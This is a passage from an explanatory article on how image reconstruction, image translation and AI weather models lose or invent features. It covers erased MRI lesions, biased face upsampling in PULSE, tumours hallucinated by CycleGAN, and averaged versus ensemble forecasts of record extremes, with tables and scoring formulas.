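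Erasure was the main failure, and hallucinations were few at every lesion size. ECLARE, the best method, lost 24% of the detectable lesions with 3 mm slices and 38% with 5 mm slices. Most of the lost lesions were among the smallest. Even in the original scans, the program had found only 53% of the expert's lesions, and 44% of those under 3 mm. Out of 100 real lesions, it would therefore find about 53 at full resolution and about 33 of those after ECLARE restored the 5 mm slices.

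Even so, every method was better than using the thick slices directly. The table gives the Dice score, which measures how much the program's outlines overlapped with the expert's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Scan | 3 mm slices | 5 mm slices |
|---|---|---|
| Thick slices, not restored | 0.522 | 0.454 |
| Cubic interpolation | 0.565 | 0.491 |
| Implicit neural representation | 0.558 | 0.496 |
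| ECLARE | 0.586 | 0.514 |
| Original 1 mm scan | 0.631 | 0.631 |

Super-resolution revealed more small lesions than it removed. Most of the lesions missing from the restored scans had therefore been lost because of the thick slices, and super-resolution failed to recover them. A clinic that already has thick-slice scans would do better to restore them, but it shouldn't treat the results as equal to thin-slice scans.

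The T1-weighted guide didn't help, probably because small white-matter lesions often look the same as healthy tissue on that type of scan. The network that used it also overestimated total lesion volume by more than 50% compared with the expert's figure. Its Dice score, which measures overlap, was close to that of interpolation, so the score didn't reflect this error, which would matter in a drug trial measuring lesion volume.

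None of the three methods was a large generative model that samples from a learned distribution of scans. Their low rate of hallucination may not apply to such models, since even perfect posterior sampling adds about as many false lesions as it misses real ones. The thick slices were simulated, a single expert drew the reference outlines, and the results depend on the program used to detect lesions. Another program, segcsvd, missed 70% of the small lesions it had detected in the original scans when the slices were 5 mm thick. A third, WMH-SynthSeg, gave nearly the same results at every thickness, but only because it had already missed most small lesions in the original scans.

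### Looking for alternatives on purpose

Repeated samples from one scan can reveal that a lesion is possible, but this takes many samples if the lesion is unlikely. At the 9.2% probability in the earlier example, three perfect samples would include at least one with a lesion only 25% of the time. Reaching 95% would take 32 samples. Diffusion models can take several minutes per image, and they do worse than these figures if their training data contained too few lesions.

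Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Detail*, found that repeated sampling from diffusion models still missed small abnormalities in knee scans. Their alternative, semantically diverse reconstructions, starts from one finished image and searches for versions that look different to a detection network but fit the same measurements:

1. The detection network marks boxes where an abnormality might be, or a doctor draws a box around a suspicious area.
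2. The program copies the image and adds a little random noise to each copy.
3. The network turns the contents of each box into features, a list of numbers that describes what the box seems to show.
4. The program changes each copy's pixels in the direction that moves its features furthest from those of the other versions.
5. If a copy has moved beyond a set distance from the original image, the program pulls it back to that distance.
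6. Wherever the scanner took a measurement, the program replaces the copy's k-space value with the real one.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat, and the original image stays in the set unchanged. Because of step 6, the versions can differ only in what the scanner didn't measure. The whole process takes about three seconds per image.

The detection network needs special training for this to work. In an ordinary network, pixel changes too small for a person to notice can alter the features. Morshuis and colleagues therefore trained theirs to keep its features stable under small disturbances, so that only visible changes would alter them much. With an ordinary network, the method did no better than repeated sampling.

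They compared sets of three images, using two diffusion models and a conventional reconstruction network that they trained three times from different starting points. With all three methods, the diverse sets revealed more of the known abnormalities than a single reconstruction or three ordinary ones. The examples include thinned cartilage and a severe ligament sprain that the first reconstruction had smoothed over. Average precision, a score that falls when false detections increase, stayed level or improved.

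The study used a second detection network in place of radiologists, so it doesn't show that doctors would find more abnormalities or avoid being misled by the extra images. It covered only the ten most common types of abnormality in the data, because the rest had too few examples. For the version with hand-drawn boxes, Morshuis and colleagues simulated the doctor's boxes by slightly shifting and resizing the true ones, which assumes the doctor already suspects the right place.

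A diverse set of images can show that the scan hasn't ruled out a lesion, and the doctor could then order more measurements. But a lesion that appears in one of three images doesn't have a one-in-three chance of being real, because the program searched for images that differ rather than drawing posterior samples.

### Why the scores hardly change

Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and worked out how little the most common accuracy score reacts to a lost lesion. This score, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), is calculated from the mean squared error (MSE):

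PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE)

where M is the highest possible pixel value. Suppose a lesion fills a fraction f of the brain, and the squared error there is r times as large as elsewhere. The error over the whole brain is then the weighted average

MSE = f · r · MSE_background + (1 − f) · MSE_background = MSE_background · (1 + f(r − 1))

If the lesion were reconstructed as well as everything else, r would be 1 and the bracket would equal 1. Erasing the lesion therefore lowers PSNR by

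|ΔPSNR| = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

Their main example is a small stroke of 100 mm³, about 5.8 mm across, in a brain of 1.2 to 1.6 litres. They set r to 100, so the typical error at the lesion is ten times that in the rest of the brain. Erasing the stroke then changes PSNR by about 0.03 decibels. For comparison, in the 2019 knee challenge, the four best entries with a quarter of the data differed by up to 0.19 decibels.

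| Lesion | Volume | Change in PSNR if erased |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny bleed | 5 mm³ | 0.001–0.002 dB |
| Small stroke | 100 mm³ | 0.03 dB |
| Larger stroke | 500 mm³ | 0.15 dB |

By the same formula, erasing a round lesion 3 mm across would change PSNR by about 0.004 decibels, and more than three-quarters of the lesions in the FLAIR study were smaller than that. These figures depend on r. If r were 1,000, erasing the small stroke would lower PSNR by about 0.3 decibels, which a developer might notice. But the developer still couldn't tell from PSNR whether a stroke was missing or noise had increased slightly across the whole image.

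The formula covers only PSNR, but other scores have also failed to reveal hallucinations in experiments. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) provoked hallucinations by making small changes to the input. The hallucinated and reliable reconstructions had almost completely overlapping ranges of PSNR, SSIM and a third error score.

Comparing scores with radiologists' judgements of the same images would show how far developers can trust the scores. Mai and colleagues found scores paired with such judgements in only 18 of the 263 studies (6.8%). None of the studies reported a rank correlation between an accuracy score and radiologists' diagnostic assessments. The true number of pairings is probably higher, because the reviewers took most of their information about methods from titles, abstracts and keywords.

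The review uses a formula to show that the loss of a lesion can go unnoticed, and it counts few researchers who have looked for such losses. It doesn't measure how often systems in use erase lesions. Mai and colleagues found one direct clinical example, in a comparison of two-minute and ten-minute brain scans of the same patients. Two radiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of 66 cases. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also had thicker slices, 5 mm instead of 4 mm, so the reconstruction may not have caused the difference.

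### Testing whether someone can find the lesion

Task-based evaluation measures how well an observer can use an image for a specific purpose, such as finding a lesion of a given size. The observer can be a radiologist or a program called a model observer. Researchers in medical imaging developed this approach decades before deep learning, yet Mai and colleagues found that none of the 263 studies used a model observer. They recommend reporting a task-based measure, or at least a separate score for the region of interest, alongside every score for the whole image.

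Task-based tests and image-quality scores can lead to different decisions about how fast to scan. In *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks*, Herman, Roca and O'Neill (2022) asked people which of two images contained a small, faint disc. The participants' performance suggested that the scanner could safely skip half of the data, while SSIM and a standard error score suggested two-thirds. In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026), a model observer had to separate details that were close together in simulated scans. A U-Net scored higher on PSNR and SSIM than a conventional method, but the observer still did worse with the U-Net's images than with full scans.

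A program that looks for real abnormalities can test many more images than radiologists can. In *End-to-End AI-Based MRI Reconstruction and Lesion Detection Pipeline*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on full knee scans, then ran it on a test set with 205 meniscal tears. It found 145 of them in the full scans.

| Reconstruction method | Tears found, R = 4 | Tears found, R = 8 |
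|---|---|---|
| CG-SENSE (conventional, no learning) | 74 | 31 |
| U-Net | 69 | 42 |
| VarNet (network that includes the scanner's physics) | 88 | 75 |

At R = 4, average SSIM did not differ between images where the detector found a tear and images where it missed one. The conventional method also lost many tears, and at R = 8 it lost more than either network. This supports Knoll and colleagues' warning that machine learning isn't the only possible cause of such losses.

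But the detector was trained on full scans, so it might have missed tears because the reconstructed images differed from those it was trained on. When Zhao and colleagues retrained it on VarNet's images at R = 4, it found 137 of the 205 tears in such images, almost as many as the original detector had found in the full scans. Much of the apparent loss may therefore have come from the detector. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the retrained detector may instead have learned to mark places where the tear was no longer visible. Radiologists would have to read the same images to settle this.

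Radiologists' readings have been more favourable at moderate speeds. Muckley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists could use knee scans at R = 4 interchangeably with standard ones. In a brain study that Mai and colleagues describe, 65 of 69 scans were good enough for possible screening at up to R = 14, although full diagnostic quality required slower scans. These results apply to the abnormalities that the patients in these studies had.

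Developers have no public dataset on which to test whether their reconstruction methods would erase a small stroke like the one in the PSNR example. The studies in the review named eleven public datasets, and none was a collection of scans showing recent strokes or bleeding in the brain. Collections of stroke scans exist, but they contain finished images without the k-space data that a reconstruction method needs as input. Hospitals have patients with recent strokes, but commercial scanners usually don't export the raw data, so outside researchers can't examine the null-space part of those images.

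## Minority faces and tumours replaced by common ones

In June 2020, a public demonstration of PULSE, a program that turns pixelated faces into sharp ones, appeared on Twitter. A day later, according to The Gradient, a user posted an image showing that PULSE had turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a white man. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* reports that PULSE also gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair and turned Muhammad Ali into a white man. In Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*, one commentator said the Obama picture stood out because viewers recognised the blurred original. With a stranger's face, they would have had nothing to compare the result with.

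### Searching for a face that fits

PULSE doesn't sharpen the input itself. It looks for a sharp face that would match the input after shrinking. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, built the search around StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face. StyleGAN had learned from portraits on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The search works as follows:

1. Pick a random list of numbers and generate a face from it.
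2. Shrink the face to the size of the input.
3. Measure the difference between the shrunken face and the input.
4. Change the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces this difference.
5. Rescale the numbers to their usual overall size, which keeps the face realistic.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat 100 times, which takes about five seconds. PULSE accepts any list of numbers z for which

‖DS(G(z)) − y‖ ≤ ε

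where G is the generator, DS the shrinking, y the pixelated input and ε a small tolerance. Neither the original face nor the probability of each matching face appears in this condition.

Many different faces can pass the consistency test described earlier. At the highest magnification, PULSE turns 16 × 16 pixels into 1,024 × 1,024, so each input pixel corresponds to 4,096 output pixels and determines little more than their average. A brown pixel could come from dark skin in strong light or from lighter skin in shade. When Menon and colleagues ran PULSE from different random numbers, it produced visibly different faces that all shrank to the same picture. A white face that matches the pixelated image of Obama therefore passes the test.

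Forty people rated the realism of PULSE's outputs 3.60 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.74 for real photographs. But the outputs were less accurate, pixel by pixel, than a smoothed version of the input. Menon and colleagues said that PULSE creates imaginary people and can't identify anyone.

### The data or the method

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer at Facebook, blamed the training data. He wrote that the same system would make everyone look African if it learned from photographs from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, replied that harms can't be reduced to biased datasets. LeCun then said he had meant only this case, and listed the training objective among other possible causes of bias.

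Menon and colleagues tested several explanations for PULSE's shift towards white faces. Neither changing the region that PULSE searched nor trying more random starting points had any apparent effect. PULSE found a matching face of some kind for 79% of photographs of Black people, 83% for white people and 90% for Latino people, which doesn't explain the shift. The researchers concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which 73% of its faces were white and 10% Black. But The Verge, in a report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, said that the artist Mario Klingemann obtained more non-white faces from the same generator and the same pixelated image of Obama by searching differently.

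Settling the dispute required varying the data and the method separately. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) did this with images of cats and dogs in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. They trained three generators on different mixes of the two animals, then used each with both PULSE and posterior sampling. Each generator's test images had the same mix as its training images, and a separate network classified each output as a cat or a dog. The table gives the results for 8 × 8 pixel inputs.

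| Training images | Cats turned into dogs: PULSE | Cats turned into dogs: sampling | Dogs turned into cats: PULSE | Dogs turned into cats: sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | 81% | 56% | 2% | 12% |
| 50% cats | 32% | 24% | 36% | 29% |
| 80% cats | 0.2% | 14% | 98% | 75% |

Both the training data and the method affected how often cats were lost. With PULSE, balancing the training data cut the share of cats lost from 81% to 32%. Switching from PULSE to posterior sampling, with the training data still at 20% cats, cut it from 81% to 56%.

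PULSE still made fewer mistakes overall than sampling on the set with 20% cats, 111 out of 625 compared with 129. Calling every animal a dog would have produced 125 mistakes. As with the lesions, a developer who looked only at total errors would choose the method that loses more of the minority.

### A group at 20%

Suppose each of 1,000 pixelated pictures has a 20% posterior probability of showing a member of some group. As with the lesions, the most probable answer never shows the group. Posterior sampling shows it in 200 pictures, correctly in 40 and wrongly in 160. It also shows the other 160 members as non-members.

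Jalal and colleagues shrank pictures to a single pixel, which leaves almost no evidence about the animal. With 20% cats, sampling should turn 100 of the 125 cats into dogs and 100 of the 500 dogs into cats, and the actual numbers were 102 and 106. PULSE turned 113 cats into dogs and 58 dogs into cats, so its results were biased towards the majority, but it did not always produce the most probable animal.

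Choosing the most probable answer can also drop the minority group when the input contains some evidence for it. If 80% of the animals are dogs and the rest are cats, a picture with features twice as common in cats as in dogs still has a two-thirds probability of showing a dog. If the system samples its answer instead, a user who dislikes the result can try again.

### Four definitions of fairness

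Jalal and colleagues defined four ways in which a reconstruction method could treat groups fairly.

| Definition | Requirement | Does sampling meet it in the 20% example? |
|---|---|---|
| Representation demographic parity | Members of every group have the same chance of coming out as members of that group | No: 20% for the group, 80% for everyone else |
| Proportional representation | Each group has the same share of the outputs as of the originals | Yes: 20% of both |
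| Conditional proportional representation | The shares also match for each possible input | Yes |
| Symmetric pairwise error | As many members of A come out as B as members of B come out as A | Yes: 160 each way |

They proved that posterior sampling is the only method that achieves conditional proportional representation for every possible grouping of images, because the outputs of any method that gives every set of images its posterior probability follow the posterior. Its errors are also symmetric, because for a given input the original and the output are independent draws from the same posterior. The probability that the original is in group A and the output in group B is therefore p(A) · p(B), the same as the other way round.

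This has the practical advantage that nobody has to decide in advance which groups exist or who belongs to them. Parity lacks this advantage, because a method can achieve it for one grouping and not for another. Suppose white, South Asian and East Asian people each have an 80% chance of coming out as members of their own group, and some South Asians come out as East Asian. Asians as a whole then come out as Asian more than 80% of the time, so the method no longer achieves parity between Asian and white people. Jalal and colleagues proved that only perfect reconstruction achieves parity for every grouping.

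Parity also conflicts with proportional representation whenever one group is a majority and the inputs can't fully distinguish it from the others. In the 20% example, a method could achieve parity by showing the group in half of its outputs instead of 20%. It would get 100 of the 200 members and 400 of the 800 others right, but total errors would rise from 320 to 500.

As with the roof racks, the same number of errors affects a larger share of a smaller group. In a test on faces, posterior sampling correctly restored 282 of 301 adults without glasses, but only 5 of 10 children with glasses. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that none of their definitions accounts for image quality. A method could therefore represent a minority in the right proportion and still draw its faces badly.

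### A skewed prior and a collapsing search

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, repeated the comparison on faces. They trained five methods on FairFace, which has roughly equal numbers of people from seven racial categories, and again on a subset that was more than 80% white. They enlarged 1,400 small test pictures, 200 from each category, and counted how often a classifier gave the output a different race from the original.

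| Method | Race changed, mostly white training set | Race changed, balanced training set |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp (a network that finds the generator's input directly) | 56% | 37% |
| A version of pSp designed for fairness | 46% | 30% |
| DDRM (a fast diffusion sampler) | 68% | 36% |
| Jalal and colleagues' posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |

Posterior sampling kept the original category in two-thirds of cases even after training mostly on white faces, though its pictures tended to be blurry. The small input pictures must therefore have contained much evidence about race, which DDRM mostly overrode when its training data was skewed. The classifier is a rough guide, since it is right for only about 71% of real FairFace photographs. Laszkiewicz and colleagues used only test photographs that it had labelled correctly.

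They also made inputs with almost no information about race by averaging many faces and shrinking the result to 4 × 4 pixels. Their scores imply that, after training on the mostly white set, about 71% of the faces from posterior sampling were white, compared with 94% from DDRM and 97% from PULSE. A perfect sampler would also produce mostly white faces here, because its prior is mostly white. With balanced training data, both samplers produced nearly equal shares of every category except Black people, who remained rare.

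PULSE failed differently on the balanced set. It stopped producing white faces, and nearly all of its outputs were labelled Southeast Asian or Latino. Its prior was now close to fair, but the search reached only a small part of what the generator should have been able to produce. This is a form of mode collapse, and adding more varied photographs doesn't fix it. A developer can distinguish the two faults by running a method many times on an uninformative input. The data needs to change if the outputs have the same mix as the training set, and the method needs to change if they are much less varied.

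You can't tell which fault a method has from its name alone. In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that 50 samples drawn for the same input with a popular technique, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), varied far less than samples from a diffusion model trained specifically to enlarge images. They suggest that DPS, despite its name, comes closer to choosing the most probable image at each step. *Local MAP Sampling for Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that DPS is equivalent to this procedure only when the relevant probabilities follow bell curves, and that choosing the most probable image at each step may not lead to the most probable image overall.

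### Tumours that follow the training collection

Training proportions can have an even stronger effect on translators, which convert one kind of image into another. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to turn FLAIR brain scans into T1-weighted ones. One network was CycleGAN, which learns from two separate collections, so the scans don't have to come from the same patients. A discriminator pushes its outputs to look like the target collection as a whole. A second network translates each output back, and training penalizes the difference

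|B(T(a)) − a|

where a is the original scan, T the translation and B the translation back. This should protect tumours, since it is hard to restore one that has gone. But the first network can encode what the second needs in the translated image without showing a recognizable tumour.

Cohen, Luck and Honari started with 1,700 simulated brain images, half of them with tumours. For CycleGAN, they kept the FLAIR training collection at 50% tumours and varied the share in the T1 collection from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. They compared it with two kinds of network trained on matched pairs of scans, so both collections had the same share of tumours. One, CondGAN, also used a discriminator, while the other only minimized the average pixel error. They used a classifier with 80% accuracy, instead of a doctor, to detect tumours in 300 translated test images.

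CycleGAN's outputs showed more tumours when the target collection contained more. It removed tumours when the target scans were healthy and added them when the target scans had tumours. If half of the source scans have tumours and none of the target scans do, a network can match the target only by removing every tumour. If 90% of the target scans have tumours, it has to add one to at least 40 of every 100 source scans.

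A translator that must match a collection of healthy images has to remove tumours, however clearly the input shows them. A skewed prior in Bayes' rule is different, because strong evidence can outweigh any prior above zero. The input contained enough information to recover the tumours, since the network trained on pixel error alone kept them in almost every version.

Matched pairs help because each scan with a tumour comes with a target that also shows it, so removing the tumour is always an error. Diagnoses from CondGAN's scans were more stable than those from CycleGAN's, but the tumours in CondGAN's output still grew as the share of tumour scans in the training set rose. The network without a discriminator was the most consistent and failed clearly only when trained without any tumour scans. It could still translate healthy scans after training on tumour scans alone, probably because those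 also contain healthy tissue. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, since CycleGAN also had a different objective and was the only network whose two training collections had different shares of tumours.

Cohen, Luck and Honari advised doctors not to interpret translated images without a way to verify them, but had no objection to using them as extra training data. *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies that applied adversarial training to cancer images, for both purposes. In virtual staining, where a network imitates a chemical stain on a tissue sample, most methods for unpaired images still build on CycleGAN, according to *From Pixels to Pathology* (2025). *Topology-aware Pathological Consistency Matching for Weakly-Paired IHC Virtual Staining* (2026) points out that CycleGAN's round-trip translation assumes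 a strict one-to-one match between the two kinds of image, which often doesn't exist.

Later methods protect lesions more directly. *Lesion-Aware Generative Artificial Intelligence for Virtual Contrast-Enhanced Mammography in Breast Cancer* (2025) adds a penalty to CycleGAN for errors inside tumour outlines, so someone must outline the tumours in the training images. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion*, found that diffusion models also hallucinate when an image contains a tumour unlike anything in their training data. They generate the unfamiliar region separately from the rest of the image, which requires no retraining and reduced misdiagnoses by 40% on a set of medical images.

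Developers may still struggle to tell whether such a remedy has worked. In tests on brain tumour scans, *HalluGen* found that three standard image scores were better for hallucinated outputs than for correct but slightly blurred ones. Two experts who marked hallucinated areas in 50 images also agreed poorly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

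## Record-breaking weather: averaged forecasts against sampled ones

Weather forecasters can check their predictions within days, so weather allows a direct comparison of averaging and sampling. In the past few years, AI models trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten the best physics-based models on standard tests. Some produce a single forecast that approximates the average of the possible futures. Others produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts (its members) that each describe one possible future.

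In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI models that produce a single forecast underestimated record heat, cold and wind. In October 2026, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) tested AI ensembles instead. In both studies, the AI ensembles beat the leading physics-based ensemble on most of the records examined.

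### Why averaged forecasts flatten peaks

Nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow quickly. The fastest-growing errors double every 1.5 to 2 days, according to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026). The same measurements are therefore consistent with many different futures, and a model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict their average, the posterior mean.

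Suppose a storm will add 10 metres per second of wind in one of two neighbouring towns, each equally likely. A forecast that puts the whole increase in one town has no error if it picks the right one. If it picks the wrong one, its squared error summed over both towns is 200, with 100 for the wind that didn't come and 100 for the wind it missed, so it averages 100. A forecast of 5 in both towns always has a squared error of 50. Training on squared error therefore favours forecasting a moderate increase in both towns, even though that can't happen.

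*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) tested this on GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, by changing the error measure used in training while keeping the network and data the same. According to Garg and colleagues, the change improved GraphCast's effective resolution, roughly the size of the smallest features it shows at realistic strength, from 1,250 km to 160 km. Further training with ordinary squared error left the forecasts too smooth, so the improvement didn't come from training longer. Training on absolute error helped only moderately.

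Garg and colleagues also ran ten AI models with very different designs, and all those trained on squared error lost fine detail. A model can blur detail and still score well on average. Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, tested six AI models on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. Several rivalled or beat physics-based forecasts of temperature, but most underestimated the peaks of extreme heat.

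### A record with a 7% chance

Suppose the possible temperatures for a city next Tuesday follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 41 °C. The record is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of breaking it is 6.7%.

The averaged forecast is 38 °C and gives no sign of a record. In an ensemble of 50 members drawn from the same distribution, about three would exceed 41 °C. The chance that none would is about 3%.

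A single random ensemble member would be much less useful, because it would predict records at the right overall rate but mostly on the wrong days.

### How ensemble models produce separate futures

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physics-based model, the IFS, 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. AI ensembles produce their members in several ways:

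- **Diffusion** models such as GenCast start each member from different random noise and use the current weather as a guide.
- **Flow matching** turns noise into a forecast by moving it along a learned direction. ArchesWeatherGen first predicts an average, then uses flow matching to generate the detail that the average lacks.
- **Training on CRPS**, the continuous ranked probability score, teaches a network to spread its members realistically. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast use this method, with random changes inside the network to make the members differ.

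CRPS compares a whole forecast distribution with the one value that occurred:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The score measures error, so lower is better. Its first term is the average distance between the members and y. The second term lowers the score when the members are farther apart, so there is no advantage in making them all alike.

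If the temperature is equally likely to be 34 °C or 42 °C, an ensemble with every member at 38 °C has a CRPS of 4. An ensemble split evenly between 34 °C and 42 °C has the same average distance from the truth, 4, but CRPS subtracts 2 for the spread among its members, leaving a better score of 2. Under squared error, the average does better, scoring 16 compared with an expected 32 for a random member. The choice of training score can therefore determine whether a model's forecasts include the hotter outcome or only the average.

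### Zhang and colleagues' test of single forecasts

Zhang and colleagues took the highest and lowest values between 1979 and 2017 for every grid cell and calendar month, and collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can account for many of the heat records, because it breaks records in neighbouring cells.

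They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). But on the record cases, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

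Zhang and colleagues interpreted this growing error as a soft cap on forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data. Physical equations have no such cap, but a network trained only on past weather may have trouble predicting anything more extreme. The researchers expected AI ensembles to face similar limits because they learn from the same historical data. By June the team was testing these ensembles, as Dumé (2026) reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*.

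### Judging forecasts only on record days

The error can grow with the margin even without a cap on the forecast. In the 38 °C example, the days that break the record average 41.9 °C, so a perfect average forecast is 3.9 °C too low on those days. On days above 43 °C, it is 5.6 °C too low. The forecast is right on average over all days, but picking out the hot ones afterwards removes the cooler days that balanced them. Van Velthoven and colleagues proved that this holds for any ideal average forecast, and that raising the threshold never shrinks the gap if the forecast information stays the same.

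This selection effect also favours exaggerated forecasts. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a perfect forecast and a second one that was always 2.5 higher. Over all cases, the exaggerated forecast had about ten times the mean squared error, 6.96 compared with 0.67. On the highest 5% of outcomes, it had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

Garg and colleagues derived a bound implying that all data-driven models underestimate record-breaking events, with an error that grows in proportion to the margin by which the record is broken. They found this pattern in two heatwaves and two winter freezes. But they tested events already known to be extreme, so even a forecast that perfectly averaged the possible outcomes could have shown an error that grew with the margin.

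Selection can't fully explain why HRES did better, though. Wessel and colleagues argue that HRES benefits on record days because a single physical run isn't pulled towards the average. But in the 38 °C example, a randomly sampled forecast would also average 38 °C on the days that break the record. Its typical (root-mean-square) error on those days would be 4.4 °C, compared with 4.0 °C for the averaged forecast. A random draw from the same distribution would therefore forecast more records but have larger errors on them. HRES's smaller errors must come from something else, such as better information, a tendency to exaggerate or the data used as the truth.

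Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found signs of exaggeration for heat. They compared HRES with three AI models on records from 2022, using a common reference. The table gives the results for heat, combined across lead times from 1 to 10 days.

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that didn't occur | Records forecast per record observed |
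|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught more of the heat records, but about two in three of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms. For cold and wind, it forecast about the right number of records, so exaggeration is a less likely explanation there.

### Scores that count every day

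Keeping the days without a record in the test removes the reward for exaggeration. The Brier score does this for a yes-or-no event. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. If the true probability is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

It is lowest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting honestly. Scores with this property are called proper. The table applies the Brier score to the 38 °C example, where p is 6.7%.

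| Stated chance of a record | Average score on record days | Average score on all days |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.062 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.067 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.93 |

A forecaster who predicts a record every day is right on every record day but has the worst score overall. However, a forecaster who gives the actual chance of a record scores only 7% better than one who never mentions records, so even a proper scoring rule can make leaving out records look like a small loss.

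To include how hot it gets, forecasters use a threshold-weighted CRPS. The ordinary CRPS can also be written as an integral over all temperatures, and the weighted version keeps only the part above a threshold t, such as the record:

∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed temperature y was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The score equals the ordinary CRPS calculated after raising every forecast and observed value below the record to the record. A forecast scores worse if it gives a record too little probability when one occurs, or any probability when none does.

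Scoring forecasts on all days still requires a judgement about which errors matter. Biegert and colleagues also used a threshold-weighted squared error, which suits single forecasts. It penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size on the other side of the threshold. HRES did worse than all the AI models on this score at longer lead times, although it had generally been best on record days alone. Someone responsible for heat warnings might well want to penalize misses more heavily than false alarms.

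### AI ensembles on the records of 2022

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast) with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022. They took the records from 1979 to 2021, then also raised the threshold beyond each record in steps based on how much the local monthly extremes usually vary from year to year. The table shows how much the AI ensembles reduced the threshold-weighted CRPS compared with the IFS ensemble, from the worst AI model to the best.

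| Record | At the record, 2 days ahead | At the record, 10 days ahead | Two standard deviations beyond it, 2 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 2–10% | 55–62% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 9–17% | 20–42% |

The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble at the record, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also about 5% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the IFS ensemble at every lead time up to ten days and every threshold up to two standard deviations beyond the record.

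The large gains for the deepest heat records rest on little evidence, since only 28 combinations of place and time went that far beyond the record. They also partly reflect false alarms from the IFS ensemble, which forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Even when the threshold was the record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat two days ahead came from cases where no record was set. Fewer false alarms make warnings more trustworthy, but they don't show that a model is better at predicting the records that occur. The evidence for deep cold records is more direct, since WeatherNext 2's average score when one occurred was about half that of the IFS ensemble.

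Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, on a finer grid and up to five days ahead. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% better than the IFS ensemble's. Weather services usually correct their ensembles statistically before issuing a forecast, and a standard correction improved the IFS ensemble's score by only 14%.

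Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records. In the 38 °C example, 28% of record days would be hotter than all 50 of its members.

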